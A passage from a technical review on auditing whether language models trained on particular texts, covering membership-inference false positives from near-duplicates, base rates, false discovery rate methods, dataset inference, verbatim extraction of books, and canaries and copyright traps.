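Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate this with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books and trains only on openly licensed pages such as Wikipedia. The null hypothesis, that the model did not train on the book, is true. The model will still very probably give the text a lower loss with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web,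 undoing everything else that the books influenced, and training a new model on the result.

In one lawsuit, authors offered ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence that OpenAI had trained on them. The same problem weakens this argument, because a model could have learned the summaries from Wikipedia.

### Near-copies in the training data

Publication also produces near-copies, because news agencies sell one story to many newspapers and each edits it a little. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how this affects a membership test. They found 200 groups of similar articles in CC-News, a public news collection, and fine-tuned 128 copies of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, each on a random selection of articles. They then ran LiRA with its cut-offs set for a 1% false positive rate, on the usual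 assumption that the training data contained neither the article nor anything close to it.

When a model had trained on near-copies of an article but not on the article itself, LiRA classified the article as a member 99.7% of the time. Articles without near-copies caused few false positives. Other scores did better, but with cut-offs set for a 5% false positive rate, their actual rates were 88% for the plain loss, 82% for Min-K%++ and 58% for the neighbourhood comparison. Training on paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the article raised the false positive rate only to 10%, so most of the effect comes from shared wording, not shared meaning.

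The error rate an auditor faces therefore depends on how many of the disputed non-members have near-copies in the training data:

- actual false positive rate = (1 − s) × rate without near-copies + s × rate with near-copies

If 10% of non-members have near-copies in the training data and the test flags 99.7% of those, a nominal false positive rate of 1% becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%.

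This seems to conflict with Duan and colleagues, who hid members from the loss test by replacing a single token. But they replaced it with a random one, which raises a sentence's loss by itself, while an edited news story reads as naturally as the original. Liu, Liu and colleagues also used fine-tuned models, which retain stronger traces of their training data than pretrained ones, so the rate for a pretrained model is probably lower.

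Whether these are errors depends on the claim being made. Under the definition of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, a passage with a near-duplicate in the training data does not count as a non-member. A newspaper may need to show that its own version was in the training data, because the developer could have licensed another paper's version of the same agency story.

Obvious fixes did not help much. Removing articles with at least 80% overlap and retraining the model still left enough similar articles to produce false positive rates above 90%. A cut-off strict enough to hold the rate at 5% even with near-copies present found 17% of the members that had near-copies and none of those that didn't. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend claiming only that the model trained on the text or something close to it. The scores support this weaker claim well, with an AUC of 0.98 on CC-News.

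Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had found the same weakness in image models. Tests with a low overall false positive rate often flagged non-members that resembled the members they had identified, at up to several thousand times the overall rate. They describe how an accused developer could use this in court by finding or generating non-members similar to each item on the accuser's list and showing that the test flags them too. The developer would not need to know how the test works. Rezaei and Liu compare this with studies of firearm matching, in which examiners try to identify the gun that fired a bullet. The error rate was 0.02% when the right gun was always among the candidates, and 1.5% in a study without that guarantee.

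### How many accusations are right

As with the publisher's 1,000 articles, the chance that a flagged text is a member also depends on how common members are among the texts tested. Take a test with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, and run it on 10,000 texts:

| Members among the 10,000 texts | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged texts that are members |
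|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.2%) | 1 | about 100 | 1% |
| 100 (1%) | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 500 (5%) | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 250 | 50 | 83% |

With 1 member in 100 texts, 5 of the 104 accusations are right. With half the texts members, 250 of 300 are. In general:

- share of flagged texts that are members = s × TPR / (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR)

where s is now the share of members among the texts tested. With the true positive rate of 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues measured, the share is 0.8% when 1 text in 500 is a member, 17% when 1 in 20 is, and 79% when half are.

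If 1 in 100 texts is a member and a test finds 5% of members, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.003% for 95% of its accusations to be right. An auditor would have to run the test on nearly 40,000 non-members to expect one false alarm, and those non-members would have to be comparable to the disputed texts.

The auditor rarely knows what share of the tested texts are members. Evidence from outside the model can raise that share before anyone runs a test. For example, a book is much more likely to be a member if it appears in a pirated collection that the developer is known to have downloaded than if its author is testing it out of curiosity.

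### Limiting the share of false accusations

Liu, Zeng and colleagues accept that a sound test of a single text is out of reach for large models, and they change the goal. Their method, PTDI, starts with a list of suspect texts and returns a shorter one. On average, non-members should make up no more than a chosen share of the shorter list. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate. The method needs a calibration set of known non-members and works with any membership score:

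1. Score all the suspect and calibration texts.
2. Give each suspect text a p-value, which is (1 + the number of calibration texts that look at least as member-like) / (1 + the number of calibration texts).
3. Estimate the share of non-members among the suspects and multiply every p-value by it. The p-values of non-members spread evenly between 0 and 1 and those of members are rarely close to 1, so the number of p-values near 1 indicates how many non-members there are.
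4. Sort the m results from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the kth is at most k/m times the chosen share, and name the first k texts. This step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once.

Suppose there are ten suspects and the chosen share is 10%. The four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.011, 0.030 and 0.070, and the rest exceed 0.3. The limits for the first four places are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so without step 3 the method flags three texts. If step 3 estimates that half of the suspects are non-members, the fourth value drops to 0.035 and the method flags four. The text with a p-value of 0.030 is on the list partly because two others had lower p-values. The guarantee therefore applies to the list as a whole, and an author whose book is on it can't claim the same error rate for her book alone.

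On the WikiMIA benchmark with a Pythia model, the actual share of false identifications was 4.9% when the chosen limit was 5%. However, the lists of identified members are short. With a limit of 10%, the method found between 1.7% and 5.9% of one model's members, depending on the score. With a limit of 30%, it found between 29% and 53%.

The guarantee depends on the calibration texts and the non-members among the suspects coming from the same distribution. Liu, Zeng and colleagues ensured this by splitting each benchmark's non-members at random between the two groups. For real audits, they suggest calibrating on texts from after the model's cutoff. But that brings back the date problem, so older non-members would get small p-values and end up on the list. The same would happen to non-members with near-copies in the training data.

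Machine-written text also breaks the assumption, and the effect depends on where the text appears. If the suspects include machine-written pages and the calibration texts are human, those pages will tend to look like members and fill the list. If an auditor generates the calibration set with a model, most scores will rate it as more like training data than they rate real members, as Naseh and Mireshghallah found, and the method will identify almost no texts as members. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested an earlier method that compares each text with synthetic variants of itself. When the share of false identifications was meant to be 5%, 13% of the method's identifications on WikiMIA were false.

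In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) developed a related method for image classifiers. It also corrects for the dependence between p-values that results from using the same calibration set for all of them. But the auditor must train several surrogate models on data from the same distribution as the target's private training set, which is hard to do for a commercial language model.

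Banaei and colleagues ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under nearly ideal conditions, with matched non-members and the twin model as the reference, and set the false discovery rate at 5%. Using the reference ratio, they identified no members, even when half of the candidates were members. Dividing each text's ratio by an estimate of its noise let them identify 54 of 4,832 members in that case, about two when a fifth of the candidates were members, and essentially none when 5% or fewer were. Screening each kind of source separately raised the 54 to 1,265, but only 48 of 1,982 arXiv papers were among them. The procedure limited false accusations here, mostly because it produced very few accusations.

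### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference relies on small traces adding up over many texts. Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced it in 2021 and later adapted it to language models. The data owner supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a held-out set, which the developer can't have used. The method combines several membership scores into a weighted sum and tests statistically whether the suspect set looks more member-like on average than the held-out set. If it does, the result is treated as a finding that the model trained on the suspect set.

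Dataset inference assumes that the suspect and held-out sets come from the same distribution, and small differences between them can mislead it. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. They then gave the method a suspect set and a held-out set, both made up of posts the model had not trained on. It wrongly concluded that the suspect set was training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post has its own subject, so even a random split left differences in wording, and these grew as they took more snippets from each post.

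Adding more texts does not remove such a bias. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts and had inserted neither set. Their collection test classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

Few authors have a suitable held-out set, so Zhao, Maini and colleagues generate one. They cut the author's texts into snippets of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune Llama 3 8B on some of them. The model then writes an ending for each remaining snippet, given its first part. The real endings are the suspect set, and the generated endings are the held-out set. A small classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, with an AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.99 for paraphrases by GPT-4.

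Because the held-out set is now machine-written, the method could mistake differences between real and generated text for evidence of membership. Zhao, Maini and colleagues correct for this by training two classifiers to separate real endings from generated ones. One sees only the text, and the other also sees the target model's membership scores. If the second does better, they attribute the difference to membership. Without this correction, the method gave a p-value below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the texts.

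They also force the weights on the membership scores to be positive. Generated endings usually have a lower loss than real ones, so a classifier with unrestricted weights could use that difference to recognize the real endings, and its success would look like a sign of membership.

The corrected method gave the right answer for all 16 parts of the Pile tested, at the usual 5% significance level. The margin was sometimes narrow, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09 for four of the 16 sets that the model had not trained on.

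The correction works only if the text-only classifier detects machine writing about as well as the membership scores do. That classifier is a two-layer network trained on 1,000 snippets of each kind. The scores come from a much larger language model, and Koike and colleagues showed that many of them also detect machine-generated text. If the scores detect generated endings better, the second classifier will outperform the text-only one even when the model never trained on the author's work. Positive weights prevent this only for scores that make generated text look like training data. The zlib score tends to make human text look like training data instead, so a positive weight on it could count human authorship as evidence of membership.

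A synthetic held-out set does not resolve the *Harry Potter* objection either. The real endings were published, so other people may have quoted or copied them, but the generated endings did not exist before the audit. A model trained on the quotations but not on the author's own pages could still predict the real endings better. The Pile's held-out texts were also mostly public and did not trigger the test, so this effect may be small for ordinary documents, but it would be much larger for a famous book.

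## How can an output be shown to be copied from training text?

Every test discussed so far needs comparable text that the model was not trained on, and most auditors cannot get it. When an output reproduces a long passage word for word, the auditor relies less on that comparison, because few explanations other than training fit. The auditor still has to find such an output, establish where its wording came from and rule out the remaining explanations.

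### Generating text and sorting it

Many later studies build on a procedure, presented at a security conference in 2021, that found the MIT licence in GPT-2's output. It ranked the model's samples by the probability the model gave each one relative to a baseline, and the top-ranked samples were then looked up on the web. One baseline was the probability the model gave the same text in lower case. Verbatim training text keeps its distinctive capitals, so a memorized passage should become much less probable without them. A web match showed that the text existed outside the model, but not that it was in the training data.

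Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how much membership scores help identify copied text. They took 1,000 passages that each occur once in the Pile and gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of each. The model wrote 20 continuations per passage, and they used each of 11 scores to pick the continuation most likely to match the original's next 50 tokens.

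Picking the most probable continuation gave the right answer for 50.8% of the passages, and the best score, Min-K%, raised this to 51.0%. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the best gain was again 0.2 points, and Min-K%++ did worse than plain likelihood on both sets. Model size mattered far more than the choice of score. Accuracy was 19.8% for a GPT-Neo with 125 million weights and 70.6% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, about half of the top picks were wrong with every score, even though the benchmark's passages were chosen to be fairly easy to extract.

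The scores helped more when Al Sahili and colleagues used them to accept or reject each top pick. This test is close to comparing memorized with newly generated text, because the model wrote every candidate, and the correct ones reproduced training text while most of the wrong ones did not. Plain likelihood had an AUC of 0.826. The best score, which compares the continuation's loss on its own with its loss after the true opening, had an AUC of 0.879. At a false positive rate of 5%, that score accepted only 40.9% of the correct picks, but about nine in ten of the picks an auditor accepted at that cut-off would be correct. Some of the "wrong" picks may also be copies of another training document, since the benchmark accepts only one continuation as correct.

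Generating first and checking afterwards also misses any memorized text the model does not write out. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that this approach leaves around 90% of partly memorized training text unexamined.

### Searching the training corpus

Someone who has the training corpus can check whether an output was copied by searching for it. Reading through trillions of tokens for every output would take far too long, so infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so each step of a search can halve the part of the list left to check. For the roughly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data behind OLMo 3, about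 43 halvings are enough to find a phrase or establish that it is absent. Building the index for that corpus took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and 52 terabytes of storage, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*.

OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses infini-gram to trace a single reply to its matches in the corpus. SimpleTrace, the tool behind that study, follows the same procedure for large batches:

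1. At each token of the output, find the longest stretch starting there that occurs word for word in the corpus.
2. Keep the stretches made of the rarest tokens, one for every 20 tokens of output. A 256-token output keeps 13.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents that contain each stretch.
4. Join overlapping stretches if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

A match found this way confirms, without estimation, that the text is in the corpus. In a test on 360 passages from three corpora, SimpleTrace found the exact text every time and the source document for 357 of them. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents.

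The method needs the training corpus, which the developers of most open-weight models have not released. It also misses close paraphrase. The researchers found that ordinary sentences that were not in the corpora still overlapped with them. The longest shared stretch averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and one reached 49. Copied text with every eighth word changed would share stretches no longer than those of an ordinary, uncopied sentence. SoftMatcha 2, another search tool, can find matches despite substituted, inserted or deleted words, so it helps detect lightly edited copies but not thorough rewrites.

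A match in the training text does not explain why the model produced the words. "Thank you!" occurs in any large corpus, and a model that writes it has not copied it from any particular source.

### How often models copy unprompted

Most extraction research gives a model the opening of a training document, which shows what the model can reproduce but not what it tends to reproduce. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* compares the two. It covers three base models, meaning models that nobody has yet tuned to act as assistants: Comma, DFM Decoder (a version of Comma with further training, mostly on Danish text) and OLMo 3 32B. The researchers generated 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and traced every output through the corpus. They used three measures:

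- full match ratio = share of outputs that occur in full in a training document
- average longest span = mean length of the longest stretch that each output shares with the corpus
- near-verbatim recall = share of a training document's words that the output reproduces in order, in long matching blocks, averaged over all the documents retrieved

Suppose a 200-token output contains 80 consecutive copied tokens. Its full match is zero and its longest span is 80. If the model changes one word in the middle of the copied part, the longest span drops to about 40, but near-verbatim recall barely changes.

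The full match ratio turned out to be misleading for natural prompts, because most of the full matches were short outputs like "Thank you!". The researchers therefore also counted the outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the corpus. The ranges cover four combinations of model and corpus:

| Prompt | Outputs with a copied stretch of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence that is not in the corpus | 0.4% to 0.9% |
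| A sentence from unseen text that resembles the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Models copied little when prompted with ordinary sentences. Their longest copied span averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 when the prompt was the opening of a training document, and near-verbatim recall was 4 to 57 times higher with those openings. With no prompt, however, models copied about as much as they did after the opening of a training document, or more, in three of the four combinations. OLMo 3's longest copied span averaged 53 tokens without a prompt and 27 after the opening of a training document.

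Most of the unprompted copies were boilerplate. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 copies the researchers inspected were coding exercises and other code, and for Comma about half were licences and code. Repeated text does not explain all the copying. When the researchers counted only stretches that occur once in the corpus, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs still contained copied text, compared with 5.1% of its outputs when the prompt was the opening of a training document.

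None of these figures is a copying rate for a commercial chatbot. Tuning a model into an assistant may increase or decrease how much it copies, and the prompts did not include requests that name a title or an author. The study does show that a targeted check, which looks only for the real continuation of the prompt, can miss most long copies. Given the opening of a training document, the models wrote that document's actual next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases, so most of the long copies came from other documents.

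### The probability of getting a passage out

A sampled output depends on chance, so a passage that fails to appear once may appear on the tenth try. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) introduced a way to calculate this. The extraction probability of a passage is the chance that the model writes it exactly, given the text that precedes it and a stated decoding rule. If p is the product of the passage's token probabilities under that rule, then:

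- chance of at least one copy in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anyone with token probabilities can compute p in one pass through the model, without generating anything. Because p is a product, small differences in the average token make an enormous difference to the passage. For 50 tokens:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the passage | Tries needed for a 90% chance of one copy |
|---|---|---|
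| 0.99 | 60.5% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 29 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 446 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | about 161,000 |
| 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Greedy decoding hides these differences, since the passage either appears or does not. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and the open model Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation ended in an ellipsis where the novel has a full stop, so a strict check would have recorded no copy. Yet the exact passage had a probability of 14.3%, or about one in seven samples. Adding the greedy version and one other near-copy brings the chance of a nearly exact copy to at least 35.8%.

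Summing the probabilities of all near-copies is not feasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ in at most two places. Sampling also takes too long, since reliably estimating a total probability of one in a thousand takes around 100,000 samples.

Cooper and colleagues use beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step (20 in their case). If the model has memorized the passage, near-copies of it are among the most probable continuations, so the search tends to find them. The sum of the probabilities of the near-copies it finds is a lower bound on the total probability that the model produces one. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

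On Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, allowing near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Both counts treat a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.1%. In some cases, the exact passage had a probability of zero while its near-copies had a combined probability above 85%. The exact passage can have zero probability because the decoding rule considered only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so one unusual comma in the original can make it impossible to generate.

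### Two hundred books

An average over random passages is a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorized. About 0.6% of passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used in training, were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. But when Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from the collection, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized effectively all of Orwell's *1984*.

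They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each stop the first 50 tokens served as the prompt, and they computed the extraction probability of the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one passage above a given probability:

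| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
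| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had been trained on both books. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, but the results depended heavily on the model and prompt length. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage at the 0.1% threshold was 49.1% with Llama 3.1 70B and 5.8% with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A model may therefore have memorized a book even if coverage is low with a short prompt.

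The researchers also tried to extract a whole book, since scattered passages do not amount to a readable copy. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and the chapter headings, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out all 304 pages nearly word for word, otherwise continuing from its own output. The result had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting books from production language models* that commercial models can also reproduce text from books.

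Two controls make chance an unlikely explanation. The first used a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no 50-token passage in it reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, well below the threshold of 10⁻³. The second used Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* that could be extracted from it were widely quoted ones, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

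The Phi 4 result also limits what an extracted passage proves. The model had almost certainly trained on those words, but they came from a source other than Coates's book. A publisher who extracts one famous sentence has shown that the sentence was in the training data, but not that the rest of the book was. Extracting long passages that nobody quotes is much better evidence that the developer had the book itself.

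### Members that nobody could extract

Extraction also misses most of what a strong membership test can detect. LiRA's top 1,000 texts included 713 training members. Even the most extractable of these had a probability of only about one in 100,000 and would have needed about 230,000 tries to extract. For a 50-token passage, that probability corresponds to an average of about 79% per token.

The gap arises because LiRA compares a passage's probability under the model with its probability under other models, while extraction depends on how likely the model is to generate the passage. If training raised that probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁵, a comparison could detect the 100,000-fold increase, but the model would still almost never output the passage. A failed extraction is therefore very weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data.

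Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared how predictable a model found passages from a book and passages from a later book by the same author. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, they used the novel he published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. They set the threshold at the probability of the most probable 50-token passage in the later book. Any passage in the older book above that threshold was more predictable than anything in comparable prose outside the model's training data.

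For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for four pairs of books lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, equivalent to an average probability of 29% to 38% per token. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Coates's book and close to 0% of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 tries. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, the same chance would require about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers propose calling text extractably memorized only if it clears the threshold and also appears within a realistic number of tries.

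Each threshold comes from a single later book, so the method has no measured false positive rate. The researchers cut quotations of older texts out of the later books, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the comparison book for *The Hunger Games*. They left the older books untouched, so any widely quoted lines in those still count as memorized. Most of the text counted as memorized in *The Da Vinci Code* is well above the threshold, however, since raising the threshold 100,000-fold lowers the memorized share only from 68.5% to 55.6%.

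### Completing text that was never there word for word

The main objection to extraction as evidence is that a model can complete a passage even if its training data never contained that exact passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected about 152,000 passages of 50 tokens whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

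When the researchers removed all training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share of passages the model could still complete fell to about 1%. The remaining passages were increasingly ones that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers also took a random sample of the 40% that had survived the looser deletion and searched the training data for similar text. They found near-copies every time, and no passage that the model had generated afresh.

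Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, got a higher figure with the recipe and data of OLMo 2. They removed from the training data 1,000 passages that the original model, with 1.5 billion weights, had memorized. The retrained model still completed 74.4% of them. They too removed only exact copies, and many of the passages were software licences and similar boilerplate, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions. Both experiments began with passages that a model could already complete, so neither percentage estimates the rate for ordinary text.

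A developer could also exploit this on purpose. Liu and colleagues took recent texts, including part of a news article, and produced up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, for example by replacing many of the tokens with random ones or switching letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on versions with half the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion weights could write out a text it had never been trained on intact. The training data shared no long run of tokens with the original, so a corpus search like SimpleTrace's would have found no long match.

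Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a passage with a near-copy in the training data counts as a member of that data, so completing it is not a false alarm. The two groups largely agree on the facts, since the deletion experiments traced surviving passages to near-copies or simple patterns, but they disagree about what an auditor can claim from a copied output. As with the near-copies of news articles, a copied output supports only the weaker claim that the model trained on the passage or something very close to it.

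### What a copied passage must be to count as evidence

The experiments point to three requirements, and the first is that the output be long enough. In the Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B, prediction alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent ten-token copies but almost none of the 50-token ones. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026), a plain-language account of the near-verbatim method, gives 50 tokens as the shortest output that researchers usually accept.

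A long passage is evidence of copying only if it would be hard to predict for a model that has not trained on it. A long list of consecutive numbers, for example, is easy to continue without having seen it. An auditor can check predictability by running the same procedure on comparable passages that the model has not seen and counting how many do at least as well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn this comparison into a p-value with the same formula as PTDI, using the unseen passages as the calibration texts. With 5,000 unseen passages, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%. The p-value controls the false positive rate for a single candidate if the candidate and the unseen passages are comparable.

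Extraction, like ordinary membership tests, requires comparable unseen text. This requirement defeats the membership tests, but extraction can tolerate a poor match much better. The plain loss often differs by only a few hundredths per token between members and non-members of the training data, so slightly newer vocabulary can hide this difference. In the book experiments, the most predictable unseen passage had a probability of at most about 10⁻²¹, while the usual threshold for extraction is 10⁻³, so the conclusion would stand even if the comparison text were a billion times too hard to predict.

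The third requirement is that the prompt must not supply the answer. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B's assistant version to repeat a passage word for word, it succeeded for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages that were not in that data. A prompt can also leak the answer less obviously. One test searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Under a slightly relaxed success rule, Llama 2 13B passed this test for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training. The prompt that produced Brunson's sentence contained several of its words.

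Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that ordinary membership scores cannot prove training, but they accept this kind of evidence and express it as a ranking. A model that had not trained on the original would be unlikely to rank the author's exact wording above every other passage that could plausibly follow the prompt. If a 50-token passage has 20 places where two wordings would be equally natural, it has 2²⁰ possible versions, about a million, and a model that had learned only the style would rank the real one first about once in a million times. This figure depends on judging which alternatives are natural, because nobody drew the author's wording at random. For a long and distinctive passage, however, the conclusion can hold even if that judgement is badly off.

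In copyright disputes, such evidence can help show whether a model contains a copy of a work and whether its outputs reproduce one, but it does not settle whether the training was lawful. Based on their experiments with books, Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the copy than when a plaintiff's lawyer needs thousands of attempts. They also consider class actions a poor fit for memorization claims, because a model may have memorized one book by a plaintiff and almost nothing of another.

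## What can data owners place in their text beforehand to make a later test sound?

Extraction helps only owners whose text a model can recite, and most models can recite very little of their training data. To test other text, an auditor needs to know how the model would have scored it without training on it, and nobody can observe that after training. An owner can get around this by adding a random string to her text before publishing it. The strings she could have drawn but didn't are then fair comparisons for the one she published.

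### Ranking a random string

Researchers call such a string a canary. Zhang, Das and colleagues describe a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. The test works as follows:

1. The owner fixes a set of N possible strings and draws one at random, each with the same probability.
2. She publishes it with the text, for instance in a part of the page's code that browsers do not display.
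3. Once the suspect model is available, she computes its loss on every string in the set and sorts the strings from lowest loss to highest.
4. If her string is among the k lowest, she concludes that the model trained on it.

The false positive rate of this test is at most k/N. The proof is short:

- Suppose the model did not train on the string, and nothing in its training depended on which string she drew. She could then just as well have drawn it after training ended.
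- The finished model gives each string a fixed loss, so at most k of the N strings can be among the k lowest.
- A random draw picks one of those strings with a probability of at most k/N.
- This holds for every model that training could have produced, so it also holds on average over training runs.

If the set has 1,000 strings and the owner counts any rank in the top 10 as evidence of training, the false positive rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. She doesn't need to retrain the model or know what else was in its training data. If the set is too large to score in full, she can rank her string among 999 others drawn the same way, and the 1% limit still applies.

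The test also remains valid if one of the 1,000 strings is the hypothetical text on which half of all models have a loss of zero without having trained on it. An owner who drew that string would face a false alarm about half the time, but she has only one chance in 1,000 of drawing it, and Zhang, Das and colleagues show that the overall false-alarm rate stays at k/N. This guarantee applies to the whole procedure, including the draw, not to any particular string.

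The proof requires that the string be drawn at random and that it influence nothing else the developer might collect. An author's choice among her drafts isn't random, and the name Harry Potter fails the second condition because it spread across the web. A meaningless string that only web crawlers read is unlikely to spread. But if another site copies the page with its hidden string, the test can't show which page the developer collected.

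### How often the string must appear

The proof limits false alarms, but it doesn't show that the test will detect a string the model trained on. Wei, Wang and Jia measured detection in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) by adding the same random string to many documents and training small models on 100 million tokens. The signal grew with the number of marked documents and levelled off at around 200. Longer strings were easier to detect because the average loss of a long random string varies less by chance. More training data weakened the signal in a model with 70 million weights but barely affected it in one with 410 million.

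Wei and colleagues tested strings that were already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, often contain hashes, which are almost random-looking codes computed from files. They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same kind. At a false positive rate of 5%, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred often but gave weak signals because most of their copies were in a single document. Spreading a string over many pages should therefore make it easier for an owner to detect.

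Wei and colleagues also tested a mark that replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, chosen at random for each word. The mark was about as detectable as a random string of 20 characters but weakened when several owners used the same technique. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, object that random strings and altered characters make pages harder for machines to read, index and search.

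### Copyright traps

Data owners can insert invented passages into their text, much as mapmakers used to add fake streets to detect copying. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues used a language model to write such passages and inserted one into each of 7,500 public-domain books, between 1 and 1,000 times per book. CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, was trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens and processed each book twice.

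Existing tests could not detect books without traps, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. For the traps, the best test was a version of the reference ratio:

| Length of the trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps with many copies were clearly detectable. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of the average book in the experiment. Even with that many copies, the AUC was 0.748, which is weak evidence about a single book. If the scores of trapped and untrapped books followed bell curves of equal width, the test would find only about 8% of the trapped books at a false positive rate of 1%. Such traps were easier to detect when their wording was unusual, with the AUC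 rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

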